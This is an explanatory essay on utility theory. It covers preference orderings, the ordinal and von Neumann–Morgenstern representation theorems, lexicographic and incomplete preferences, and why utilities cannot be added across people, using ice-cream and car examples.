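# Utility functions over complete outcomes, and whether any preference can be rational

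## Preferences, outcomes and utilities: the basic ideas

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the outcomes an agent prefers get higher numbers. Economists use such functions to model how people choose. Philosophers use them in decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires should guide its choices. Designers of artificial agents use them to specify what a machine should aim for.

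The standard artificial intelligence textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (4th edition, 2020), covers the main ideas in a short passage of its chapter *Quantifying Uncertainty*. Russell and Norvig define an outcome as a completely specified state. A state's utility is always relative to an agent, so the same state can rank high for one agent and low for another. On their view, we cannot call someone irrational for preferring jalapeño bubble-gum ice cream to chocolate chip, even if the preference seems odd. Chess players' utilities also need not match the points that the rules award for a win, a draw or a loss.

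The word "utility" can mislead newcomers because some early utilitarians used it to mean a sensation with a certain intensity and duration. Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, explains that in modern usage a utility only indicates where an option stands in someone's ranking, and that people do not seek or accumulate utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a history of the concept of preference, traces how economists came to treat preference as basic and utility as derived from it.

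### Acts, outcomes and rankings

An act is something an agent can do, and an outcome is what results from it. Agents have preferences over these outcomes (Poole and Mackworth 2023, *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*). For example, buying an ice cream cone is an act. Its outcome is the whole state of affairs that follows, described fully enough to include everything the buyer cares about, which might include the flavour, the price, the weather and the company. Agents can also have preferences about things they cannot affect. Hausman's example is a man who prefers that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, although nothing he does could determine whether one does.

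Suppose that Rosa is at a counter that sells chocolate chip, vanilla and jalapeño bubble-gum, and that her three possible afternoons differ in nothing she cares about except the flavour. We can then refer to each outcome by its flavour. Rosa *weakly prefers* one flavour to another if she ranks it at least as high. The usual symbol is ≽, so that x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y, by this agent's lights". The other two relations follow from this one:

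- Rosa *strictly prefers* x to y, written x ≻ y, if x ≽ y and it is not the case that y ≽ x.
- Rosa is *indifferent* between x and y, written x ~ y, if x ≽ y and y ≽ x.

Suppose Rosa strictly prefers jalapeño bubble-gum to chocolate chip and is indifferent between chocolate chip and vanilla. Decision theorists ordinarily require a ranking like hers to be complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the standard definitions. A ranking is *complete* if, for any two options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both, if the agent is indifferent). It is *transitive* if, whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z, it is also true that x ≽ z.

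So far Rosa has ranked two of the three pairs, and completeness requires her to rank jalapeño bubble-gum against vanilla as well. She ranks jalapeño bubble-gum at least as high as chocolate chip, and chocolate chip at least as high as vanilla, so by transitivity she must rank jalapeño bubble-gum at least as high as vanilla. This preference must also be strict. If she were indifferent between the two, vanilla would be at least as good as jalapeño bubble-gum. Since chocolate chip is at least as good as vanilla, it would then be at least as good as jalapeño bubble-gum too, which contradicts her strict preference for jalapeño bubble-gum over chocolate chip.

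Three flavours make three pairs, and completeness requires Rosa either to prefer one flavour in each pair or to be indifferent, which allows 27 possible patterns. Only 13 of them are transitive: six strict orders, six with a single tie, and one in which Rosa is indifferent among all three. But neither condition favours any particular flavour, so swapping "vanilla" and "jalapeño bubble-gum" throughout an acceptable pattern gives another acceptable pattern.

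An agent often does not know what an act will lead to. If the server at a noisy counter mishears one order in ten, then asking for jalapeño bubble-gum might give Rosa that flavour with probability 0.9 and vanilla with probability 0.1. Decision theorists call such an option a *lottery*, and Russell and Song, in *Rational Decisions*, would write this one as [0.9, jalapeño; 0.1, vanilla]. Hausman applies the term to the choice of a woman who wonders whether to approach a lost dog. She thinks it 60% likely that she will return the dog to its owner, 30% likely that it will run off, and 10% likely that it will bite her and then run off. Her choice depends on how much she cares about each outcome as well as on these probabilities. If she minds a bite far more than she values the dog's return, she will keep her distance. An act with a certain outcome counts as a lottery that yields that outcome with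 probability 1, so theorists can treat every option as a lottery and every preference as a preference between lotteries.

### Choosing and judging

In everyday usage, saying that Rosa *prefers* jalapeño bubble-gum can mean several things. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who found seven interpretations of "to want to", and suggests that "prefer" is no less ambiguous. Two readings matter for decision theory.

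On the choice reading, preferring jalapeño bubble-gum means being disposed to choose it when the alternative is also on offer. The economist Paul Samuelson developed this idea from 1938 onwards, and it became known as revealed preference theory. According to Hausman, Samuelson had a philosophical motive for wanting to rid economics of mental states that nobody can observe. Part of the programme succeeded. Suppose someone's choices are consistent, in the sense that she never picks only y from a menu containing x after having picked x from a menu containing y. An economist can then construct a complete and transitive ranking that fits all her choices.

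On the judgement reading, a preference is the agent's view about which option is more desirable, and this view helps to explain the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists read preference this way. Hausman adds that the judgement must be total, meaning that it takes in everything the agent considers relevant. In ordinary talk, we might say that a woman prefers an evening with her friends but stays at home because she promised to babysit. An economist would say that, given the promise, she preferred to stay at home.

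Hausman's main argument against the choice reading comes from *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo takes poison because he falsely believes Juliet is dead. He could in fact have eloped with her, so if choice defined preference, he would have preferred death to eloping with Juliet, which he clearly did not. We can't infer a preference from a choice without assuming something about what the chooser believed. Johanna Thoma has proposed using the chooser's beliefs to define the objects of choice. Romeo would then have chosen death over a life without Juliet, which sounds right. But Hausman replies that choices described this way can't be observed without information about beliefs, and I see no way around this for anyone who shares Samuelson's original motive.

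The two readings differ most over completeness. On the choice reading, completeness looks trivial, because whether Rosa leaves the counter with one cone, another or none, what she does will count as a preference. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) records the usual defence, that "people, in the end, make choices", and Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, call completeness "almost a truism" for preferences of this kind. They say "almost" because completeness also requires the agent to make the same choice again under the same conditions. A series of wavering choices might therefore show that Rosa violates completeness, though no single choice could.

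On the judgement reading, completeness is a substantial and doubtful claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether it is better that two more people in the world learn to read or that two more people reach the age of sixty. Many of us have no view, which is different from being indifferent. Someone who was exactly indifferent would have to favour the literacy option as soon as it covered three people, since three new readers are better than two and two were already as good as the alternative. But someone who had no view about the original choice may well have none about this one either.

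John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave utility theory its modern form in 1944, acknowledged that it might be more realistic to allow for cases in which a person can neither say which of two options she prefers nor say that they are equally desirable. Robert Aumann went further in 1962, calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and finding it hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) quotes the passage at length.

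*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) reports an online experiment that measured how often people cannot say which of two options they prefer. More than 1,300 people compared simple money gambles, such as one that paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day turned out to be a verb and $14 if it did not. Subjects could say that they did not know which gamble they preferred. The experimenters estimated each person's preferences from the pairs that person ranked, then paid them according to what the estimate predicted for a question they never faced, so subjects had no reason to rank a pair they were unsure about. In the main sample, 39% of subjects left at least one pair unranked, but only about 3% of all comparisons went unranked.

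When the same subjects made the comparisons without the option to abstain, they violated transitivity far more often, and 95% of them reversed at least one strict preference that they had stated when they were free to abstain. Some of these reversals are surely slips, but they clustered on the questions that other subjects had left unranked, which suggests that many people were choosing without a settled preference. These results don't settle whether leaving a pair unranked is irrational, but they do show that a choice can be a poor guide to a judgement, even among very simple gambles.

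One way to defend the standard theory is to weaken its demand for complete preferences. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists hold that a rational agent may have gaps in her preferences so long as she could fill them without breaking any other condition. Rosa's unranked pair was a gap of this kind. Hausman suggests treating completeness as a limit on where the theory applies, since a person who cannot compare two options cannot choose between them on the basis of reasons. Gilboa and colleagues use two rankings. The first contains only the preferences that the agent could justify to any reasonable person, and it has gaps. The second covers every pair, because she has to decide, but for these preferences she need only be confident that nobody could show her to be wrong.

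Incomplete preferences raise a problem that agents with complete preferences never face. Lederman illustrates it with a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She has no preference for or against giving up two oranges for four apples, or giving up two apples for four oranges. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two trades she makes. On average she gains one apple and one orange, and she would certainly prefer that to what she has, which suggests that she should want the toss. Yet however the coin lands, she will end up with a trade that she does not prefer to what she has, which suggests that she should not. Both lines of thought are attractive, but they cannot both be right. Lederman proves that the conflict is general and resolves it by giving up one of the standard conditions on lotteries.

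The positions are roughly reversed for transitivity. If a preference is a judgement about which option is better, transitivity seems to follow from the meaning of "better than", as John Broome has argued. Larry Temkin disagrees. If speed matters most when we compare one pair of cars, safety for the next pair and beauty for the last, he sees no reason why the three verdicts should be transitive. If a preference is a pattern of choice, transitivity is a prediction about behaviour, and it can fail for innocent reasons. Hausman imagines a long series of options in which nobody can tell adjacent options apart. A person may treat each option as equal to the next and still care a great deal about the difference between the first and the last.

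### The claims in the textbook passage

Russell and Norvig's few sentences contain three claims, and accepting one of them does not commit anybody to the others.

Representation theorems show mathematically that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described by a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes. For a single function to describe them, the preferences must be complete. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so a single function cannot represent a pair of outcomes that an agent has left unranked.

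The claim that no preference is irrational in itself is a philosophical one, which its defenders usually trace to David Hume. The theorems do not establish it. They apply to sensible and absurd preferences alike, so a critic can accept the mathematics and still think that some perfectly consistent preferences are irrational.

The rules of chess fix the score of a draw whatever the players prefer, but a draw's utility to a player depends on how that player ranks it among the other ways the game could go. This distinction between score and utility holds whether or not Hume was right about tastes.

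## How a ranking is turned into numbers

Suppose the ice cream counter adds pistachio, and Rosa ranks it below jalapeño bubble-gum but above chocolate chip and vanilla, which she still ranks equally. The simplest way to turn her ranking into numbers is to count, for each flavour, how many of the four it is at least as good as, including itself. Jalapeño bubble-gum gets 4, pistachio gets 3, and chocolate chip and vanilla get 2 each. The flavours Rosa prefers have higher numbers and the two she ranks equally have the same number, so these counts are a utility function for her preferences.

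If an agent's ranking of a finite set of outcomes is complete and transitive, we can turn it into numbers by counting. Let u(x) be the number of outcomes that x is at least as good as. We need to show that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y.

- Suppose x ≽ y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as every outcome that y is at least as good as, so x's count is at least as high as y's.
- Suppose x is not at least as good as y. By completeness y ≽ x, so y's count is at least as high as x's. In fact it is higher, because y is at least as good as itself and x is not at least as good as y.

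Conversely, the order of the numbers is complete and transitive, so any ranking that a utility function represents must be too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states both directions as the ordinal representation theorem: for a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive.

In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman illustrates the result with a list on lined paper. Jill writes the foods she prefers on higher rows and puts foods she ranks equally on the same row. Every food has a row because her preferences are complete, and no food needs more than one because they are transitive. She can then number the rows however she likes, so long as higher rows get higher numbers.

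That freedom is why theorists call this kind of utility ordinal. Rosa's counts of 4, 3, 2 and 2 could just as well be 100, 7, −5 and −5. More generally, for any strictly increasing function f, f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), so the new numbers represent the same ranking. We therefore can't conclude from the original counts that Rosa likes jalapeño bubble-gum twice as much as vanilla, or that pistachio lies halfway between them.

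### Rankings that no numbers fit

With infinitely many outcomes, counting fails because two outcomes can each be at least as good as infinitely many others. If the outcomes can be arranged in a list, we can give the first a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and let u(x) be the total weight of the outcomes that x is at least as good as. No total exceeds 1, and the earlier proof still works.

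But some infinite sets are too large to list, and for these the theorem can fail. In Hausman's example, Helen ranks cars by fuel efficiency and considers acceleration only to break ties. Decision theorists call such preferences *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Helen's ranking is complete and transitive, but if efficiency and acceleration can each take any value on a continuous scale, so that each car is a pair of real numbers (e, a), no utility function represents it.

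To see why, suppose that some function u did. For each level of efficiency e, consider a slow car (e, 0) and a fast car (e, 1). Helen prefers the fast one, so u(e, 0) is less than u(e, 1), and there is an interval of numbers between them. At any higher level of efficiency e′, Helen prefers even the slow car to the fast car at e, so the interval for e′ lies above the interval for e. The intervals for different levels of efficiency therefore never overlap.

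Each interval contains at least one fraction, and no two intervals share a fraction because they do not overlap. So there must be at least as many fractions as levels of efficiency. But the fractions can all be put in a list, and Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain all the real numbers. There are therefore more levels of efficiency than fractions, which is a contradiction, so u cannot exist.

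Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complains that finance textbooks get this case wrong, citing Fama and Miller, who state that completeness and transitivity are enough for a utility function to exist even when the options form a continuum.

In 1954 Gérard Debreu supplied the usual remedy by adding a condition called continuity. If every car in a sequence is at least as good as a car y, and the sequence gets closer and closer to a car x, then x must also be at least as good as y. Likewise, if every car in the sequence is no better than y, then x must be no better than y. Helen's preferences violate this condition. Suppose y is the fast car (30, 1), and the sequence is the slow cars (31, 0), (30.5, 0), (30.25, 0) and so on. She prefers each of them to y because it is more efficient, but they approach (30, 0), which she ranks below y. Debreu proved that any complete, transitive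 and continuous ranking of such options can be represented by a continuous utility function.

A ranking can have a utility function without being continuous. It has one exactly when some listable set of options is dense in the ranking, meaning that whenever the agent prefers x to y, some member of the set is at least as good as y and no better than x. *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* (Varma 1989) describes this condition as well known. Helen's ranking fails it too. Only a car with efficiency e can rank between the slow and fast cars at e, so the set would need a different member for every real number, which is too many to list.

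Hausman finds it hard to see what would be irrational about violating continuity, as Helen does, and her example supports him. If manufacturers reported efficiency and acceleration only to the nearest tenth, there would be finitely many cars on the market, and we could represent her ranking by counting. It would be strange if her rationality depended on how precisely manufacturers report these figures.

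We can also represent Helen's preferences by letting utilities be lists of numbers, compared like words in a dictionary. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, proved that every complete and transitive ranking has a utility function of this kind. For Helen, the list is the pair (e, a). Some rankings need far longer lists, and Varma points out that even an infinite sequence of numbers is sometimes too short.

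### Measuring the gaps with lotteries

Ordinal utilities cannot guide an agent who faces lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two lotteries, each with two equally likely prizes. The prizes in the first have utilities of 2 and 4, which average 3, and those in the second have utilities of 0 and 5, which average 2.5. But if the numbers are only ordinal, we may replace the 5 with a 10, since it is still the highest of the four. The second lottery then averages 5, so it now ranks above the first, although nothing about the agent has changed.

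Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, solved this problem by using probabilities to measure the gaps between outcomes. Suppose Rosa ranks pistachio between vanilla, which is among her worst flavours, and jalapeño bubble-gum, which is her best. We offer her a choice between pistachio for certain and a lottery that yields jalapeño bubble-gum with probability p and vanilla otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and the pistachio when p is close to 0. Suppose she is indifferent when p is 3/4. If we set the utility of vanilla at 0 and that of jalapeño bubble-gum at 1, the lottery's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75, so pistachio's utility is also 0.75. If she had been indifferent when p was 1/10, pistachio's utility would have been only 0.1, barely above vanilla's.

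This number lets us work out preferences that Rosa has never expressed. The server at the noisy counter mishears one order in ten and hands over vanilla, so asking for jalapeño bubble-gum has an expected utility of 0.9. Even if Rosa can be sure of getting pistachio by pointing at the tub, she should still ask for jalapeño bubble-gum. She should point at the pistachio instead if the server mishears more than one order in four.

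This method assumes that Rosa values a lottery at the average of its prizes' utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that assumption from four conditions on her preferences. Completeness and transitivity must now hold for lotteries as well as outcomes, and the two new conditions are continuity and independence. Here x, y and z may be outcomes or lotteries, and [p, x; 1−p, z] is the lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise.

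- *Continuity*: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then there is some probability p such that y ~ [p, x; 1−p, z].
- *Independence*: for any z and any p above 0, x ≽ y if and only if [p, x; 1−p, z] ≽ [p, y; 1−p, z].

They also assumed that an agent treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to the single lottery with the same overall probabilities. Someone who enjoys the suspense of several draws violates this assumption unless we count the suspense as part of the outcome.

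This continuity condition concerns probabilities, unlike Debreu's, but it rules out a similar kind of preference. Someone who ranked lotteries by the chance of survival, and considered money only to break ties, would violate it. She would refuse to take any risk of death, however small, for $10. Many people say they would refuse too. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which carries a very small risk of death. This is a good reply to people who would cross, but it does not show that someone who refused to cross would be irrational.

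Independence requires an agent to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common when comparing them. Suppose that, whatever Rosa orders, there is a one in five chance that the freezer has failed and only vanilla is left. That chance should not affect whether she prefers to order jalapeño bubble-gum or pistachio, because her order matters only if the freezer works. Independence is the most disputed of the four conditions, because many people violate it in a pair of choices between gambles that Maurice Allais devised in 1953.

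### Why the four conditions are enough

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) sets out the proof in steps that are easy to follow using Rosa's flavours as an example. Suppose she meets all four conditions.

The proof begins by showing that a larger chance of the best flavour is always better. Rosa might be offered either a 0.9 chance or a 0.6 chance of jalapeño bubble-gum, with vanilla otherwise. The 0.6 lottery is equivalent to playing the 0.9 lottery with probability 2/3 and getting vanilla with probability 1/3. She prefers the 0.9 lottery to vanilla, so by independence she would rather play it for certain than play it with probability 2/3 and otherwise get vanilla. The same argument works for any two probabilities.

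For any flavour, continuity implies that some lottery between jalapeño bubble-gum and vanilla is exactly as good as that flavour. There is only one such lottery, because a larger chance of jalapeño bubble-gum would be better and a smaller one would be worse. We can therefore define the flavour's utility as the chance of jalapeño bubble-gum in this lottery.

We can now show that Rosa ranks all lotteries by their expected utility. Consider one that yields jalapeño bubble-gum with probability 0.2, pistachio with probability 0.4 and vanilla with probability 0.4. Pistachio is as good as its matching lottery, so by independence we can substitute that lottery for it without making the whole better or worse. Every draw now ends in either jalapeño bubble-gum or vanilla, and the overall chance of jalapeño bubble-gum is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.5, which is the expected utility of the original lottery. We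 can reduce any lottery in the same way to a chance of jalapeño bubble-gum equal to its expected utility. Since Rosa always prefers a larger chance of jalapeño bubble-gum, she prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The proof also shows how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers. Suppose that another function, u′, represents the same preferences by expected utility. Any flavour x is as good as a lottery that yields the best flavour with probability u(x) and the worst with probability 1 − u(x), so u′ must give x the average

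u′(x) = u(x) · u′(best) + (1 − u(x)) · u′(worst).

If we write a for u′(best) − u′(worst) and b for u′(worst), this becomes u′(x) = a·u(x) + b, where a is positive because the best flavour has the higher utility. Conversely, any function of this form represents Rosa's preferences, because multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the order of the averages. For example, if vanilla has utility 1 and jalapeño bubble-gum has utility 5, then a = 4, b = 1, and pistachio has utility 4.

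Temperature scales can be changed in the same way, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying and adding. This kind of change preserves ratios of differences, so the step from vanilla to pistachio is three times as large as the step from pistachio to jalapeño bubble-gum on both of Rosa's scales. It doesn't preserve ratios of the utilities themselves, so jalapeño bubble-gum has 1.33 times the utility of pistachio on one scale and 1.25 times on the other. The construction also doesn't relate Rosa's unit to anyone else's.

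Squaring Rosa's utilities, by contrast, would preserve their order but misrepresent her preferences about lotteries. Pistachio would fall to about 0.56, while the lottery she considers equally good would still average 0.75.

Li checked the whole argument with Lean 4, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018) had already published a machine-checked version in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*. Li's proof starts from a continuity condition that looks weaker than the usual one. It requires only that some mixture of the best and worst options be better than the middle option and some mixture be worse. Li then proves that some mixture is exactly as good as the middle option. These checks rule out gaps in the reasoning from the four conditions to the conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the conditions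 or the assumption about compound lotteries.

### When one function is not enough

Completeness is the condition that Aumann doubted most. To see what happens without it, suppose the counter also sells mango sorbet, and Rosa has no view about whether it is better or worse than pistachio. We try to measure mango against lotteries between jalapeño bubble-gum and vanilla. She prefers the lottery when the chance of jalapeño bubble-gum is above 0.9, and mango when it is below 0.6. In between, she has no preference but isn't indifferent either, so no single number can describe her attitude to mango.

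Two utility functions can together represent Rosa's preferences. Both assign 1 to jalapeño bubble-gum, 0.75 to pistachio and 0 to vanilla, but one assigns 0.6 to mango and the other 0.9. Rosa weakly prefers one option to another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high on both functions. Pistachio has a higher utility than mango on one function and a lower utility on the other, so she has no preference between them. A 0.95 chance of jalapeño bubble-gum has a higher expected utility than mango on both, so she prefers that chance to mango.

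Theorists call this the expected multi-utility model. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) states that, in general, the agent reserves judgement when two functions in her set rank the options in opposite orders, and that a set with only one function gives ordinary expected utility. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that incomplete preferences over lotteries can be represented this way if they are transitive and meet suitable versions of continuity and independence. Their set of functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Adding these averages doesn't change Rosa's preferences, because an option that does at least as well as another on both of her functions also does at least as well on any average of the two.

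The result is even easier to prove without lotteries. Suppose that the ranking is transitive and that every outcome is at least as good as itself. For each outcome z, define a function that assigns x the value 1 if x ≽ z and 0 otherwise. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity, x scores 1 on every function on which y scores 1. If x is not at least as good as y, then y scores 1 and x scores 0 on the function for y. Hence x ≽ y exactly when x scores at least as high as y on every function.

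Adding up these functions gives us back the counts we started with. If Rosa's ranking is complete, the total preserves all of it. If it has gaps, the total still gives higher numbers to the outcomes she prefers, but it also ranks the pairs she left unranked. Which outcome in such a pair gets the higher number depends on how many other outcomes each one beats, and we could change the result by adding a few more flavours to the counter. So we can always represent incomplete preferences over finitely many outcomes with a single function, but only by adding preferences that the agent doesn't have.

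*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) describes the whole set of utility functions that fit an agent's preferences. If Rosa considers jalapeño bubble-gum at least as good as pistachio, then swapping pistachio for jalapeño bubble-gum is a favourable swap. A utility function is admissible if no favourable swap lowers it. Aryal proves that when there are finitely many outcomes, x is at least as good as y exactly when every admissible function gives x at least as much utility as y. Each favourable swap gives a simple inequality between two utilities, so a computer can test whether a new preference follows from the ones already known.

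Aryal also shows that lexicographic preferences like Helen's are still a problem if the functions must be continuous, for the same reason as before. Any continuous function that ranks each of the cars (31, 0), (30.5, 0), (30.25, 0) and so on at least as high as (30, 1) must also rank their limit, (30, 0), at least as high. Every function in a set of such functions would therefore rank (30, 0) at least as high as (30, 1), which Helen does not.

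The multi-utility model implies an answer to the puzzle about the consumer who has no settled rate of exchange between apples and oranges. Suppose each of her utility functions gives every apple one fixed positive value and every orange another. An orange is worth three apples on some functions, and an apple is worth three oranges on others, so each trade raises her utility on some functions but not on all. But a coin toss between the trades gains her one apple and one orange on average, which raises her expected utility on every function. According to the model, she should therefore prefer the toss to not trading, even though she will not prefer whichever trade it gives her. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to give up independence or find another representation.

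When the functions disagree, the model leaves the agent's choice undetermined. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) treats the preferences on which all the functions agree as the ones the agent is confident about, and studies complete rankings that extend them. One such ranking comes from the cautious expected utility model, published in 2015. For each function, we find the sum of money worth exactly as much to the agent as the lottery, and then value the lottery at the lowest of these sums. This rule always yields a choice and never overrides a preference on which the functions agree. But the caution comes from the rule itself, since a bolder agent could have the same set of functions and use the highest sum instead.

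### Whether utility explains choice

On the standard reading of the theorems, saying that Rosa ordered jalapeño bubble-gum because it had more utility for her than the other flavours only means that she ordered it because she preferred it. We gave it the highest number because she prefers it, so the number doesn't explain her choice. Hausman traces the mistake of thinking it does to the older idea of utility as something like pleasure.

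The same holds for cardinal utilities, although they look more like measurements of something in Rosa's mind. Preferences between lotteries come first, and the utilities of outcomes are derived from them. The History of Economic Thought Website's *The Early Debates* notes that the economists who first argued about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem often missed this.

The earlier claim that the step from vanilla to pistachio is three times as large as the step from pistachio to jalapeño bubble-gum holds only if we value lotteries by averaging. We could instead replace each of Rosa's utilities with 10 raised to that power, so that jalapeño bubble-gum gets 10, pistachio about 5.62 and vanilla 1, and value a lottery by raising each prize's number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The lottery with a 3/4 chance of jalapeño bubble-gum and a 1/4 chance of vanilla then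 comes to 10^0.75 × 1^0.25, or about 5.62, which matches pistachio as before. The new rule ranks every lottery exactly as expected utility does, because its result is always 10 raised to the power of the expected utility. But the two steps are now nearly equal, at about 4.62 and 4.38.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* works through several examples of this kind, mostly for the probabilities that represent an agent's beliefs, and distinguishes two responses. Constructivists hold that preferences are fundamental and that the numbers only describe patterns in them, so descriptions that fit the same preferences do not really conflict. Realists hold that the numbers represent psychological states that exist independently of preferences and help cause them. Realists need only believe that these states have some structure that the numbers capture, not that there are literally numbers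 in anyone's head.

The theorems do not support one response over the other. They show that preferences meet certain conditions if and only if a certain kind of function exists, which does not settle whether either fact explains the other.

Constructivists can still find uses for utility. We predicted what Rosa would order at the noisy counter from her attitude to a different lottery, and the prediction could have turned out false. Utilities even help, in a sense, to explain her order, since we can say that she risked the vanilla because the risk was small and pistachio was not good enough to make up for it. Hausman insists that economists need explanations of this form, which account for preferences between acts by citing beliefs about their consequences and preferences among those consequences. Otherwise, economists could explain a choice only by saying that the agent preferred it. But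 it is Rosa's probabilities and her other preferences that explain her order. The numbers let us state those preferences briefly and combine them.

*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021) defends a behavioural reading of preference, utility and probability. On this view, we learn about a person's more basic desires by looking for patterns in her preferences, and a behavioural notion of preference serves that purpose better than a mental one. Those desires may be real, but on this reading "utility" does not refer to them.

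On the rival reading, utility measures how strongly the agent wants an outcome, and she chooses an outcome because she wants it most. This seems closer to ordinary experience. Rosa may be able to tell, without considering any lottery, that pistachio is nearly as good as jalapeño bubble-gum and much better than vanilla.

Judgements like these are enough to build a cardinal scale. Caldini (2022), in *On the notion of measurable utility*, assumes that an agent can rank the differences between outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves, and proves that under suitable conditions a utility function represents both rankings. Ragnar Frisch had the idea in 1926, and Lloyd Shapley gave a version of it in 1975. When outcomes have several parts, we can also build a scale from trade-offs. If moving from a small cone to a medium one makes up for losing a certain topping, and moving from a medium cone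 to a large one makes up for exactly the same loss, we can treat the two moves as equal steps in utility. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs of theorems that build utilities from such trade-offs.

The hard question for realists is whether these scales agree with the one we get from lotteries. Suppose Rosa judges pistachio to be exactly halfway between vanilla and jalapeño bubble-gum, but dislikes gambling. She will give up a guaranteed pistachio for a gamble between the other two only if the chance of jalapeño bubble-gum is at least 3/4. Comparing differences gives pistachio 0.5, whereas the lottery method gives it 0.75. A constructivist can simply accept 0.75 as her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. A realist has to say that 0.75 reflects both how much she wants pistachio and how much she dislikes risk. But the theorem guarantees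 only the lottery scale, so on this view it does not provide a measure of what the realist is interested in.

Some researchers have hoped to settle the matter by studying the brain, claiming that particular neural areas literally compute utility. *The futile search for true utility* gives empirical and conceptual reasons for economists not to base their analyses on any such quantity. This is a serious objection to replacing the economist's notion with a neural one, but it doesn't show that desires have no strength. A realist can still say that Rosa's stronger desire for jalapeño bubble-gum caused her to order it. The number we obtained from her attitude to lotteries would then only be evidence of how strong that desire was.

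## Why a utility belongs to one agent

Suppose Anna, playing White, has just checkmated Boris. Her utility function might give this state of the world a 1, while his gives it a 0. Anna ranks it above the other ways the game could have ended, and Boris ranks it below them. The numbers don't contradict each other because each reflects only one player's ranking, just as a town can be an hour's drive from Leeds and four hours from London. So when we talk about the utility of White's win, we have to say whose utility we mean.

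### Adding two people's utilities

Suppose Rosa and her friend Sam have to share a tub of ice cream and can't agree on the flavour. Rosa's utilities are 1 for jalapeño bubble-gum and 0 for vanilla. Sam likes vanilla best and chocolate chip least, so we give these 1 and 0, and his attitude to lotteries between them puts jalapeño bubble-gum at 0.4. It is tempting to settle the matter by adding:

| | Rosa | Sam | Sum |
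|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño bubble-gum | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Vanilla | 0 | 1 | 1 |

But Sam's preferences don't fix the zero or unit of his utility scale, so we may multiply all his utilities by 10. He now gives jalapeño bubble-gum 4 and vanilla 10. The sums become 5 for jalapeño and 10 for vanilla, so vanilla wins, although neither person's preferences have changed.

If they buy vanilla instead of jalapeño bubble-gum, Rosa loses 1 of her units and Sam gains 0.6 of his. Vanilla therefore has the larger sum exactly when one of Sam's units counts for more than about 1.67 of Rosa's, and their preferences don't determine how much it counts for. Whenever two people disagree about a pair of outcomes, some permitted rescaling will change which outcome has the larger sum. Rescaling can't do this when they agree, because multiplying by a positive number never turns a gain into a loss.

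Adding 100 to all of Sam's utilities, by contrast, would raise both sums equally and leave the winner unchanged. The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing utility differences from comparing utility levels. Utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of utilities, need to compare only differences. Anyone who judges a society by its worst-off members, as John Rawls proposed, has to compare levels, and adding 100 to Sam's utilities could change who counts as worst off. Harsanyi thinks everyday comparisons mostly concern differences, as when he can't use his ticket to a Mozart concert and asks which of his friends would enjoy it most.

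Two people's utilities aren't comparable just because their preferences are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who rank all options alike, including every lottery. For one of them the options might range from a living hell to a dream come true, and for the other from bad to quite bad. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, quoted in List's *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002), similarly worried that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, and that we could never discover this if the difference were the same in all directions.

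Few people are willing to give up such comparisons. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, point out that someone who gives $5 for a mosquito net surely loses less than the child who sleeps under it can expect to gain. Comparisons also matter for voting and public policy. Kenneth Arrow proved that if we rule them out, no method of combining individual utilities into a collective ranking meets four modest conditions. List notes that some methods meet all four once we can compare people's utility levels or differences, or at least say who is above and who is below a shared zero.

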